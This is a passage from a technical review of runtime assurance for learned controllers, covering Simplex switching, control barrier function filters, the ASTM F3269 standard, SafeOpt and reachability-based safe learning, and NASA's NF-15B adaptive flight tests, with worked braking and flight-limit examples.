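The best-known form of runtime assurance is older than the York report. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues proposed the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it was running. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It works as follows:

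1. Engineers list the states that must never occur, such as a collision or a stall.
2. They design a simple fallback controller and verify it by conventional methods.
3. They work out the safe set, which contains the states from which the fallback can avoid every forbidden state from then on, despite the limits of the actuators and the worst disturbances in the operating domain.
4. In service, the untrusted controller normally has control. At regular intervals, the monitor checks whether the system could leave the safe set before the next check.
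5. If it could, a switch gives control to the fallback.

A system that starts inside the safe set stays there because the fallback always takes over in time. The proof does not depend on how the untrusted controller works.

The safe set has to exclude both the forbidden states and any state from which no controller can avoid them. For example, a car doing 10 m/s two metres from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

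For an aircraft, engineers often describe the safe set with a Lyapunov function, a number V computed from the state that keeps falling while the fallback is in control, much as the energy of a swinging pendulum falls through friction. So the fallback can never carry the system out of the region where V is below some fixed value c. If that region contains no forbidden state, it is a safe set, and the monitor only has to check that V stays below c.

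Sha's example from practice was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which a simpler, older secondary controller can stabilise it.

### When must the car brake?

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. The fallback applies the brakes, which are guaranteed to slow the car at 5 m/s². Stopping from a speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) metres, or 10 m in this case. The safe set therefore consists of all distances d and speeds v for which

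d ≥ v²/10

If the monitor watched continuously and the brakes acted at once, it could leave the learned controller in charge until the obstacle was exactly 10 m away. But suppose the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² in the meantime. In the worst case, before the next check:

- the car travels 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m
- its speed rises to 10.2 m/s
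- the distance it needs to stop rises to 10.2²/10 = 10.40 m

The monitor must therefore switch if the obstacle is closer than about 11.4 m. If it is slightly further away, the learned controller can keep control for another tenth of a second, and full braking after that will still be enough.

The extra 1.4 m depends on how hard the learned controller can accelerate. Limiting its authority therefore reduces both the damage it could do and the margin, but the margin shrinks only slightly here because most of it is the distance the car covers between checks.

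### Filtering commands instead of switching

In the Simplex scheme, the car brakes as hard as it can at the last moment. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues object in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) that abrupt switching takes control away from the pilot or the main controller and often abandons the task. A safety filter instead passes safe commands through unchanged and alters unsafe ones as little as possible.

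Many such filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the state x that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For the car, it can be the spare distance, h = d − v²/10. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 2h. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller, and at the edge of the safe set it may not shrink at all. To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave at least one command that satisfies this condition, within the limits of the actuators, for every state in the safe set. From the permitted commands u, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's command u_L:

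minimise (u − u_L)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

In the braking example, let a be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. At 10 m/s, the spare distance changes at a rate of −10 − 2a. With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes −10 − 2a ≥ −2(d − 10), which simplifies to

a ≤ d − 15

At 17 m, the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s². At 15 m it may only hold its speed, and at 13 m it must brake at 2 m/s² or more. The limit reaches the full 5 m/s² of braking at 10 m, but the car will have slowed by then and won't need all of it.

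In *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) simulated both methods on a similar problem. The car started 8 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, and its main controller never braked. The switching version braked at the full 5 m/s² once the car reached the edge of the safe set, 3.6 m from the obstacle. The barrier filter braked more smoothly but earlier. By its formula, it began to intervene at 6.6 m, so it overrode the main controller 3 m sooner than the switching version did. A steeper α would let the filter intervene somewhat later but make the braking more abrupt.

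Singletary and colleagues avoid the optimisation by blending two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × desired command + λ × fallback command

The fallback controller's weight, λ, is zero well inside the safe set and rises to one as the system approaches the edge. Researchers have tested this method on a modified F-16 fighter with a human pilot.

### Fitting the design into standards

The American standards body ASTM first published a standard for runtime assurance in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), was written for drones but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. Its architecture resembles Simplex but adds an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor or fallback uses it. The standard separates the bounds that keep the aircraft safe from the threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing a bound counts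 as a failure of the runtime assurance, so the threshold must lie far enough inside the bounds to prevent that. For the car, the bound is the obstacle and the threshold is 11.4 m.

Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group, including experts from the FAA and Boeing, wrote *ASTM F3269* during the revision. According to the paper, the monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level that the function they bound would have needed. If a failure of the learned controller could destroy the aircraft, all three must meet level A. The architecture keeps the same standard of evidence but applies it to small conventional programs instead of thousands of weights.

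The working group also requires that, at every point where the learned controller is meant to operate, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developer must supply it or exclude that point. This gives developers a principled way to choose the operating domain of a conservative configuration.

One appendix describes an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A verified fallback takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, and as a further backup the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The current edition also aims to let developers upgrade the unverified function after certification with few changes to the approval. This makes sense if the safety case never relied on how the old version behaved. However, ASTM wrote that no aviation authority had yet accepted formal guidance for certifying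 commercial drones with such functions, so following the standard did not guarantee approval.

Outside aviation, cars and industrial machinery follow functional safety standards, which require developers to show that they have reduced each risk to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues describe how a safety filter fits in. They write the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × chance that it leads to a critical event × chance that nothing can control the event × chance that the harm is then severe

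The filter acts on the third factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a learned controller behaves hazardously once in 100 hours, that one in ten of these cases becomes critical, and that half of the uncontrolled events cause severe harm. To keep the rate of harm below one in a billion per hour, the filter can fail in at most one of every 500,000 critical events. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take 1.5 million critical events without a failure. The claim must therefore rest mainly on a proof about the safe set.

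Ideally, such a proof would reduce the third factor to zero. Hess and colleagues say that real systems can only approach this, because the proof assumes that the disturbances and actuator limits are fully known and that the sensors measure the state perfectly. Other engineers must also have identified the hazards and the operating domain correctly, since the filter enforces only the limits they give it. Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce testing but leave open by how much. Certifying the safe set could take as much work as validating the original controller.

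Despite these limits, the basic design has changed little as the learned parts have grown. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer even for machines that use large language and vision models.

### When the safe set is too small

A reliable fallback can still make the learned controller nearly useless. If the car's verified fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², perhaps to avoid throwing passengers forward, the monitor must switch to it at about 21.8 m instead of 11.4 m. In traffic with 15 m gaps between cars, the learned controller could never drive at 10 m/s, however good it was.

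Engineers can make the fallback stronger, or they can find more of the states from which it already works. The most complete method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats control as a game in which one player chooses commands to stay safe and the other chooses disturbances to cause harm. A computer solves the game on a grid of states and finds the largest possible safe set, apart from numerical errors. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, and an aircraft described by 12 variables needs 10²⁴, far too many to store. Control barrier functions take little computation to use once found, but engineers have no general method for finding them, and the ones they construct by hand are usually too conservative.

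Another approach is to start with a small set of obviously safe states and enlarge it during operation. Singletary and colleagues simulate the fallback several seconds ahead from the current state. That state counts as safe if the simulated path respects every limit and ends in the small set. Hess and colleagues describe a related filter that searches for any safe path to such a set. In their example, a car must be able to stop within a planning horizon of 1.5 seconds. Braking at 5 m/s² caps its speed at 7.5 m/s, so a car at 10 m/s would need a horizon of at least two seconds. Both methods need an accurate model of the vehicle and enough computing power to finish each calculation in time.

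### Late detection and needless switching

The margin the monitor needs grows quickly with delay. The table repeats the calculation for the original fallback, assuming the learned controller accelerates at 2 m/s² until the brakes act.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered in that time | Speed when braking begins | Stopping distance | Monitor must switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
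| 0.1 s | 1.0 m | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m | 11.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.3 m | 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 17.4 m |
| 1 s | 11.0 m | 12 m/s | 14.4 m | 25.4 m |

The delay has to cover everything between the state becoming dangerous and the brakes taking effect, including the time the sensors need. A monitor that waits for several readings to agree before reacting raises fewer false alarms but needs a wider margin.

False alarms matter because monitors check often. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million is a false alarm, the fallback will take over needlessly about once every 28 hours. In a car, this could mean emergency braking on a clear road with other traffic close behind.

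The switch can also flip back and forth between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. The fallback brings the system back inside the safe set and returns control, and the learned controller promptly drives it to the edge again. A designer can reduce chattering by keeping the fallback in control for longer, but the system then uses the learned controller less.

### Shared sensors and hidden states

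Suppose the car's speed sensor reads 10% low and the monitor uses the same sensor as the learned controller. When the car is moving at 10 m/s, the monitor calculates with 9 m/s and lets the car come within 9.4 m of the obstacle before switching to the fallback. In the worst case, the car hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s, even though the fallback and the switching rule both worked as designed.

*A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* shows how easily engineers can overlook this kind of fault. Rushby modelled two computers that calculate the same command and shut down if their results differ, then used a program to search the model for every possible way to break a claim about the design. The design turned out to depend on three assumptions, one of which was that when both computers receive the same input, that input is correct. If the wiring that distributes the sensor data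 gives both computers the same wrong value, they agree on a wrong command and neither shuts down.

The ASTM architecture partly addresses this with an input manager, which uses known laws of behaviour to compare independent measurements. For example, it could check the speed reading against how fast the measured distance to the obstacle is falling. This would catch the 10% error, as long as the two sensors don't fail together.

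Vision is harder, because there may be no independent measurement of what the camera sees. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the FAA, analyses a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each connected to a frozen neural network and a filter that discards unusual images. But the study's hazard analysis classes the loss of all three outputs as catastrophic, just like a wrong output. If an unfamiliar scene makes all three filters discard their images, the system avoids a wrong output but still can't locate the runway.

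Such a common failure is plausible. The network in the study was trained on simulated images from all conditions, but its error was still four to six times as large at night as at other times. Darkness would affect all three cameras at once. For the design to be safe, another sensor or a pilot would have to take over the steering.

Some dangerous states can't be measured directly. Alexander and colleagues note that an aircraft generally has no sensor for structural damage, so the control system has to infer from the aircraft's motion that something has changed. It must do this early enough to act and accurately enough to avoid entering an emergency mode in normal flight. A system that can't detect the change would have to give the adaptive controller full authority at all times, and the developer would then have to validate that controller in every condition.

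*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended Simplex to cover some physical failures as well as software faults. It added a monitor that estimates how far the real system has departed from its model, and a fallback designed to tolerate such departures. This fallback can handle a wider range of problems, but someone must still justify the limits of that range.

The monitor's own code also needs checking. NASA uses a tool called Copilot to turn short specifications into monitoring programs for experimental vehicles. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks, by mathematical proof, whether the generated code matches the specification. It uncovered several errors in Copilot, including unsafe use of memory and a function that returned 1 for the sign of zero instead of 0. The developers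 have fixed them. The proof shows only that the code follows the specification, so engineers still have to show that the specification describes the right danger.

### Damaged aircraft and ordinary flight

In the usual Simplex design, an untrusted controller flies the aircraft and a trusted one takes over when needed to keep it safe. Using adaptive control to save a damaged aircraft reverses these roles. The conventional controller flies the aircraft until it can no longer control it, and then the adaptive controller takes over.

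Rushby doubted that anyone could certify an adaptive controller to take over when an aircraft is damaged. A certifier would need to know what damage the system is supposed to handle, and he thought it almost impossible to specify that usefully. For example, part of a wing surface might come off cleanly or stay attached and flap. He concluded that the design might as well assume an undamaged aircraft. He also considered automatic switchover between controllers "impossible to certify" and thought pilots would never use a manual switch. Adding a guardrail doesn't solve the problem, because it would have to be removed before the adaptive controller could help a damaged aircraft, and deciding when to remove it is as hard as deciding when to switch controllers.

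In the safety-case paper, he had been more hopeful. If an aircraft is otherwise doomed, a regulator might accept an adaptive controller supported by weak evidence, but would have "extreme concern" about whatever activates it. He suggested monitoring the assumptions in the aircraft's safety case and switching to the adaptive controller only when one of them proved false. If the safety case were complete, the switch would happen only when conventional control could no longer save the aircraft.

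This makes the monitor extremely important. Rushby explains that if a main system fails once in 1,000 demands, and a simple backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing any fault, the pair may fail only once in a million demands. But a monitor that can trigger unusual behaviour can also trigger it by mistake while the main system is working, so the small chance that the monitor is faulty is no longer multiplied by the chance that the main system fails. In 1997, for example, an automatic check on an Airbus A300 rejected a genuine roll rate as implausible and blanked the pilots' instruments during a recovery.

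Rushby's pessimism about damaged aircraft seems justified for now. The safe set depends on how the aircraft responds to its controls, and nobody knows how it will respond after unknown damage. A monitor can detect that the aircraft is behaving strangely, but it can't calculate which controller would do better.

He also considered flying with the adaptive controller all the time while keeping its adjustments small. The conventional part of the controller would stay stable as long as the adjustments were small, and they would stay small as long as the conventional part behaved well. A monitor could enforce the limit. This would avoid the switch, but the controller would still not be a fixed algorithm.

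Rushby found Simplex attractive for fine adjustments in ordinary flight. A learning controller could also replace many of the gain settings, while crude conventional controllers kept the aircraft within safe limits. Because the conventional controllers would only have to be safe, they could need far fewer settings and should cost less to develop and certify. The developer would have to weigh this saving against the size of the safe set. A cruder fallback can usually recover from fewer states, so the monitor would have to intervene earlier and more often. In this use, though, a needless intervention would normally only make the aircraft somewhat less efficient.

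## How limits can widen as data reduce uncertainty

A clean service record is weak evidence for giving a learned controller more authority, so engineers who want to raise its limits need a model that predicts what happens beyond the commands they have already tried. Control theorists have worked out how such a model can improve during operation and how far the limits may widen as it improves. Under this theory, the first limits have to be tight because a safety guarantee must hold for every model that fits the data, and many models fit when there is little data.

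### Braking with unknown brakes

The braking example in the previous section assumed that the brakes could slow the car at 5 m/s². Suppose the engineers know only that the brakes can slow it at more than 2 m/s². The monitor's calculation must then use 2 m/s². Ignoring delays, a car at 10 m/s needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 m to stop, so it must keep 25 m of clear road ahead. Once the engineers learn from data that the brakes exceed 4 m/s², 12.5 m is enough. The required distance halves because the engineers know more about the brakes, not because the brakes have improved.

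The first few measurements bring most of the benefit. Suppose the true value is 5 m/s² and a single trial stop measures it with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². The average of n stops has a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the engineers subtract two of these to be cautious. If the averages come out at exactly 5, the required distance shrinks as follows:

| Trial stops | Braking power the engineers can count on | Clear road needed at 10 m/s |
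|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 m/s² | 25.0 m |
| 1 | 3 m/s² | 16.7 m |
| 4 | 4 m/s² | 12.5 m |
| 16 | 4.5 m/s² | 11.1 m |
| 100 | 4.8 m/s² | 10.4 m |

Averaging assumes that the brakes perform the same way at every stop. On a wet road they might slow the car at only 3 m/s², and a car that kept 12.5 m clear would hit the obstacle at 5 m/s. More trial stops on dry roads would make the engineers more confident in an estimate that is wrong for wet roads.

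In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) describe the same trade-off for any controller whose safety depends on a model. If designers assume that the model's error could be large, the safe set shrinks and may be empty, but if they underestimate the error, the guarantee no longer applies to the real machine.

### SafeOpt: testing outward from a safe setting

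Engineers sometimes want to tune a controller without a good model of the vehicle. SafeOpt, an algorithm introduced in 2015, searches for better settings by experiment while avoiding those that might be unsafe. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting from results at nearby settings and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near tested settings and grows with distance, at a rate that depends on how smoothly the engineers assume the results vary.

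The algorithm works as follows:

1. The engineers supply at least one setting that they know to be safe, and a threshold below which the safety score must not fall.
2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to all the results so far.
3. For each candidate setting, it subtracts a margin, such as two standard deviations, from the predicted score. It allows the setting only if the remainder reaches the threshold.
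4. Among the allowed settings, it finds those that might be the best and those whose results could bring new settings into the allowed region.
5. It tests whichever of these has the most uncertain result, and then returns to step 2.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the model predicts a score of 0.5 for some setting, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lower bound is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1, so the algorithm bars the setting even though it is probably safe. Tests of nearby settings then reduce the standard deviation to 0.15. If the prediction stays at 0.5, the lower bound rises to 0.2 and the algorithm allows the setting.

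Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) first used SafeOpt on a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned two gains in the position controller of a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. The algorithm could choose from 10,000 combinations, including some certain to crash the drone. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and the algorithm scored five seconds of flight. The algorithm started from gains that were stable but performed poorly. Within 30 experiments it found a smooth, fast response without testing any setting that scored below the safety threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which uses the same kind of model but has no safety rule, would have begun with a setting that makes the drone unstable.

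The threshold has to be somewhat lower than the starting controller's score. Even the settings closest to the starting one have slightly uncertain results, so their lower bounds fall just below that score. A rule that the system must never do worse than it does today would set the threshold equal to the starting score, and the algorithm could then never allow a new setting.

That experiment used the performance score as the safety score, which can be misleading because a controller with high gains may track its target well on average and still overshoot or demand too much of the actuators. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) let engineers set several safety limits separately from performance. They proved that, with a probability the engineers choose, no setting tested in the whole series breaks any limit. The algorithm also gets close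 to the best setting it can safely reach. It cannot reach better settings that lie beyond a band of unsafe ones unless someone supplies a safe starting point on the far side.

The flight experiments departed slightly from the theory by using a fixed margin of two standard deviations, which roughly limits the chance of a mistake in each experiment instead of over the whole series. With normally distributed errors, the true score falls more than two standard deviations below the prediction 2.3% of the time. If all 30 experiments had been right at the edge of the allowed region, with independent errors, the chance of at least one being unsafe would have been about 50%. Many were further inside, so the real risk was lower. But by the rule of three, 30 safe experiments show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in ten would be unsafe.

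### Recomputing the safe set in flight

SafeOpt evaluates a setting only after a complete run. Fisac and colleagues' method protects the vehicle from moment to moment, so any learning algorithm can experiment during the run. It uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which finds the largest safe set by modeling control as a game against a worst-case disturbance.

Here the disturbance stands for everything the vehicle model leaves out. A Gaussian process estimates it from the difference between predicted and measured accelerations, and the computer solves the game for disturbances within the estimate's 95% range. As data narrow that range, the game includes fewer possible disturbances, so the safe set can grow. At the edge of the set, a computed safe policy takes over from the learning controller.

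Fisac and colleagues proved that the safe policy can keep the vehicle inside the safe set as long as the real disturbance stays within the assumed range all along that set's edge. The policy can still do this if the range is wrong somewhere on that edge, provided the range is right all along the edge of a smaller set from the same calculation that still contains the vehicle. But the 95% applies to each state separately, and the chance that the range is right along a whole edge may be much lower.

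In the first flight test, a quadrotor began in mid-air with an untrained controller. The safe policy allowed for unexplained accelerations of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction. The quadrotor immediately fell, but the safe policy applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The quadrotor never crashed, and after about a minute the learning controller was roughly following a path between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m.

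In the second test the computer updated the safe set during the flight. The first update used only ten seconds of data and widened the set too far. A separate check, which compared new measurements with the model, found disturbances close to the limit of the assumed range and immediately switched to the safe policy, which kept the drone away from the ground. The next update used 20 seconds of data and produced a set larger than the original but smaller than the first update's. The check did not intervene again.

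The third test used a lighter drone and a fan that the model did not account for. The drone hit the ground several times with the check turned off, but when the check was on, the safe policy kept the drone out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight.

The check used in these flights gave a weaker guarantee than the main theorem because it tested the model's credibility only at the drone's current state. Checking a whole edge was impractical because the available methods could efficiently handle only about 25 points at a time. The safety calculation also had only two variables, height and vertical speed.

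### Planning only where the model is good enough

A predictive safety filter looks for one safe path from the current state instead of solving the game for every state. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a version that works with an uncertain model learned from data.

At each step, the filter looks for a plan that begins with a command as close as possible to the learned controller's. The plan must respect every limit, avoid regions where the model is too inaccurate, and end in a small set of states the engineers already know to be safe. If the learned controller's command can begin such a plan, the filter passes it through unchanged. If the filter finds no full-length plan, it uses a shorter one that completes the previous plan.

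Small prediction errors add up along a plan, so the filter keeps a larger margin for later steps. In the paper's example, the margin is 2% of each limit one step ahead and about 36% nineteen steps ahead. As the model improves, plans may pass through more of the state space within the same physical limits, and the filter changes fewer commands.

Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that the system will stay within its limits at all future times with at least a chosen probability. The proof assumes that the model's errors are small enough for the margins, that feedback can correct small departures from a plan, and that a valid plan exists at the start. If the model is too poor to give a first plan, engineers have to improve the model or change the margins before operation can begin.

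In a test of the filter, a simulated pendulum had to learn to swing from hanging down to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of simulated time, and never broke a limit. The same learning algorithm did break limits when it ran without the filter. The margins were chosen by running simulations, because the theorem shows only that suitable values exist.

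A proof of this kind can fail abruptly. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), by the same two researchers, warns that even a minor departure from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. The paper adds a second calculation that treats the limits as soft. This calculation always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works.

Recent work extends these filters to models made of neural networks, which can represent more complicated machines. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, train several networks to predict the next state. Each also estimates how much of the variation is random noise. Where data are scarce the networks tend to disagree, so the filter calculates

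certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + variance of the networks' predictions)

With a noise variance of 1, the certainty is 0.8 when the networks' predictions have a variance of 0.25 and 0.2 when they have a variance of 4. The filter averages the certainty over the state variables and accepts only plans whose average stays above a chosen level, so the region where it can plan grows with the data.

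Earlier filters of this type did not account for disagreement among the networks and often failed. The new one was substantially safer during learning on standard benchmarks, and the controllers performed about as well as those trained without a filter. However, the tested version was a simplification of the one in the proof. The proof also assumes that the networks have almost no systematic error where certainty is high, but networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong.

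Neural networks can also represent the safety condition, for example as a control barrier function. Someone then has to check that the network satisfies the mathematical requirements. Checking every state leads to the same growth in grid points as reachability. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a method that checks only the region the system could reach in the next few moments. Checking a single path takes only about as many points as the grid has along one variable.

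When tested on a satellite rendezvous task, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation. It can warn of a problem before the system reaches it, but the warning may come in the middle of an operation. This method therefore makes a verified fallback more important, because the fallback must be able to take over at that point.

### What a cautious system doesn't learn

Tight limits on a learned controller prevent the commands that would show whether the limits could be looser. For example, a car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² can make thousands of safe stops without anyone learning whether it can brake at 4 m/s². Each stop shows only that the brakes can deliver at least the deceleration the controller commanded.

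Interventions also make the remaining data less useful. In the first quadrotor flight, the safe policy took over so often at the beginning that the learning algorithm received little data on the effects of its own commands. Fisac and colleagues report that this slowed learning.

Often the solution is to run a demanding test in a safe place. If the car brakes as hard as it can with 100 m of clear road ahead, it has plenty of room even if the brakes are weak, and that single stop provides far more information than a thousand gentle ones. SafeOpt similarly chooses uncertain settings already classified as safe, which are usually at the edge of the allowed region. A few planned tests could provide evidence that may take a long time to gather by only counting uneventful hours of ordinary service.

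Data from one situation can also help in another. The 2016 version of SafeOpt can use what it learns from a drone flying at one speed to narrow its predictions for another, so it needs fewer tests at the new speed. The safety guarantee requires at least one setting that is known to be safe at every speed the drone encounters. If there is none, the algorithm has to stop and request input from an expert.

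These methods don't help when every informative test is dangerous. Engineers can't work up to severe wing damage in small, safe steps, for instance, so they still depend on simulation.

### When the assumptions are wrong

Every method here relies on an assumption to extend results from tested conditions to untested ones. Suppose engineers test a learned correction limited to 2 degrees of elevator and measure a safety score of 0.6, where anything below 0 is unsafe. They assume that the score falls by at most 0.2 for each extra degree. SafeOpt's original rule would then allow any limit up to 5 degrees. If the score really falls by 0.4 per degree, it reaches 0 at 3.5 degrees, and a test at 5 degrees would score -0.6. A more cautious assumption of 0.6 per degree would allow only 3 degrees at first, and widening the limit would take more tests.

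The smoothness assumption can't simply be estimated from the data, because SafeOpt chooses its own experiments and estimating smoothness from their results can produce misleading confidence ranges. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore used their own judgement to fix the smoothness in advance. The guarantee thus depends on an engineer's opinion about how quickly safety can worsen as the settings change, and a reviewer would need to examine that opinion at least as closely as the proof.

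Machines also change as parts wear and loads shift. If a model gives last year's measurements the same weight as today's, its uncertainty will be too small. Fisac and colleagues suggest including time in the Gaussian process so that old data gradually count for less. Without fresh measurements, the uncertainty would rise again and the safe set would usually shrink, so a limit could tighten as well as widen.

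SafeOpt is also hard to scale, because each extra gain would multiply its 10,000 combinations by 100.

All these methods need a safe starting point. Even the untrained quadrotor had a safe policy before its flight, and the 2026 filter assumes an initial controller that keeps the system within its limits while it collects the first data. A conservative configuration can provide such a starting point, which is perhaps the strongest theoretical argument for certifying one first.

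### From a proof to an approval

A theorem about safe learning has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system stays within its limits with at least this probability". Before approving a wider limit, a regulator must decide whether the assumptions hold for the particular machine and whether the probability is high enough.

These experiments allow a far higher chance of error than aviation does. For a normal distribution, reducing the 2.3% chance of error to one in a billion takes a margin of about six standard deviations instead of two. In the SafeOpt example, the setting with a predicted score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would then have a lower bound of −0.4. The algorithm would bar it until more tests had reduced the standard deviation to about 0.08. Even then, the engineers would be assuming that errors follow a normal distribution six standard deviations from the mean,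 which no realistic number of tests could confirm. Hess and colleagues similarly note that when engineers derive safe sets from noisy measurements, the boundaries are usually only probabilistic.

These algorithms can also move their limits faster than anyone can review the changes. The quadrotor, for example, switched to a new safe set about 12 seconds into its flight. The regulator could approve a fixed outer limit, backed by a conventionally verified fallback, and let the algorithm adjust its own limits inside it. These adjustments would need no separate approval because the safety case would not rely on the learning. But the controller could never gain more authority than the outer limit allows.

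To go beyond that limit, developers could run an algorithm such as SafeOpt in a test programme, freeze the best setting and submit it with the results. The regulator would then assess a learned controller with a fixed design, and the theorem's guarantee would mainly protect the test vehicles. This fits existing certification methods better, although the controller would no longer adapt in service. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, calls for new ways to certify systems in which perception and control are closely intertwined. It also calls for control systems that respond to events outside their known safe sets, for which the methods described here offer no guarantee.

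## What flight and laboratory tests have shown

Several teams have tested limits, monitors and fallbacks on real machines, where delays, modelling errors and human pilots can disrupt a design that worked in simulation. NASA documented one such programme in unusual detail.

### Learning in flight on the NF-15B

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter, the NF-15B, with three small neural networks that kept learning in flight and were meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) explains that a conventional controller produced the roll, pitch and yaw commands, and the networks added corrections to them. Each network was a weighted sum of a few signals, with 23 weights in all. Eighty times a second, the learning rule changed each weight in proportion to the tracking error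 multiplied by that weight's input signal. A second term pulled the weight back towards zero.

The conventional controller ran on four redundant channels, but the networks ran on a single research computer with no backup. The engineers therefore had to assume that the networks could suddenly command a full deflection. An aircraft with a jammed control surface needs a large, steady correction to fly straight, so they couldn't just clip the corrections to a small value. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe their solution, a "floating limiter", in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. It had fixed outer limits, and a correction that crossed them switched the networks off at once. A narrower window inside those limits could drift slowly to follow the correction.

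Suppose, with invented numbers, that the window extends 2 units either side of its centre and that the centre can move 1 unit a second. A rapid wobble of 1.5 units passes unchanged, and so does a slow drift to 6 units, because the window follows it. A sudden jump to 6 is cut to 2, then allowed to rise by 1 unit a second. The networks could therefore make large corrections only gradually. If the correction stayed at the edge of the window for too long, the limiter switched the networks off.

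The engineers also limited the size of the weights and gave the learning rule dead zones, ranges of error too small to cause learning. They flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set each dead zone 20% above the errors they saw, so that the networks would not adapt to a healthy aircraft.

*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) lists two sets of flight limits that the pilot could select. The tighter set allowed up to 2.1 g and a roll rate of up to 75 degrees a second, and the wider set allowed up to 5 g and 300 degrees a second. Both required the aircraft to stay between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95. If the aircraft left the selected limits, control returned automatically to the conventional control laws.

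One planned monitor, an onboard model of the structural loads, never flew because it needed more memory than the flight computer had. The team had wanted it because a frozen tail surface forces the others into unusual positions, which can overload the structure. They instead restricted the flights to manoeuvres whose predicted loads stayed within 70% of the design limit, and watched the loads from the control room. Bomben and colleagues later concluded that the model would have been too inaccurate for an onboard monitor anyway, because they had to keep correcting its limits after flights.

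The team began with small control inputs and worked up to hard turns and rolls. Two test pilots then flew in close formation with another aircraft, first with everything working, then with the left stabilator frozen, and finally with it frozen and the networks learning. The stabilators, the movable horizontal tail surfaces, provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one frozen, pulling the stick back produced half the usual pitching force and made the aircraft roll more than it pitched.

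The pilots rated each flight on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Ratings below 4 are in the best band. Both pilots gave precise formation flying a 2 when there was no failure.

| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
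| 2 degrees below | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees below | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The project aimed to improve the pilots' ratings by one whole band, but the ratings with the networks off left little room for that. Pilot A's rating with the networks off improved from 5 to 3 between two attempts because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. With the networks on, pitch control generally felt better, but pilot B twice ran into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's response and each sustains the other.

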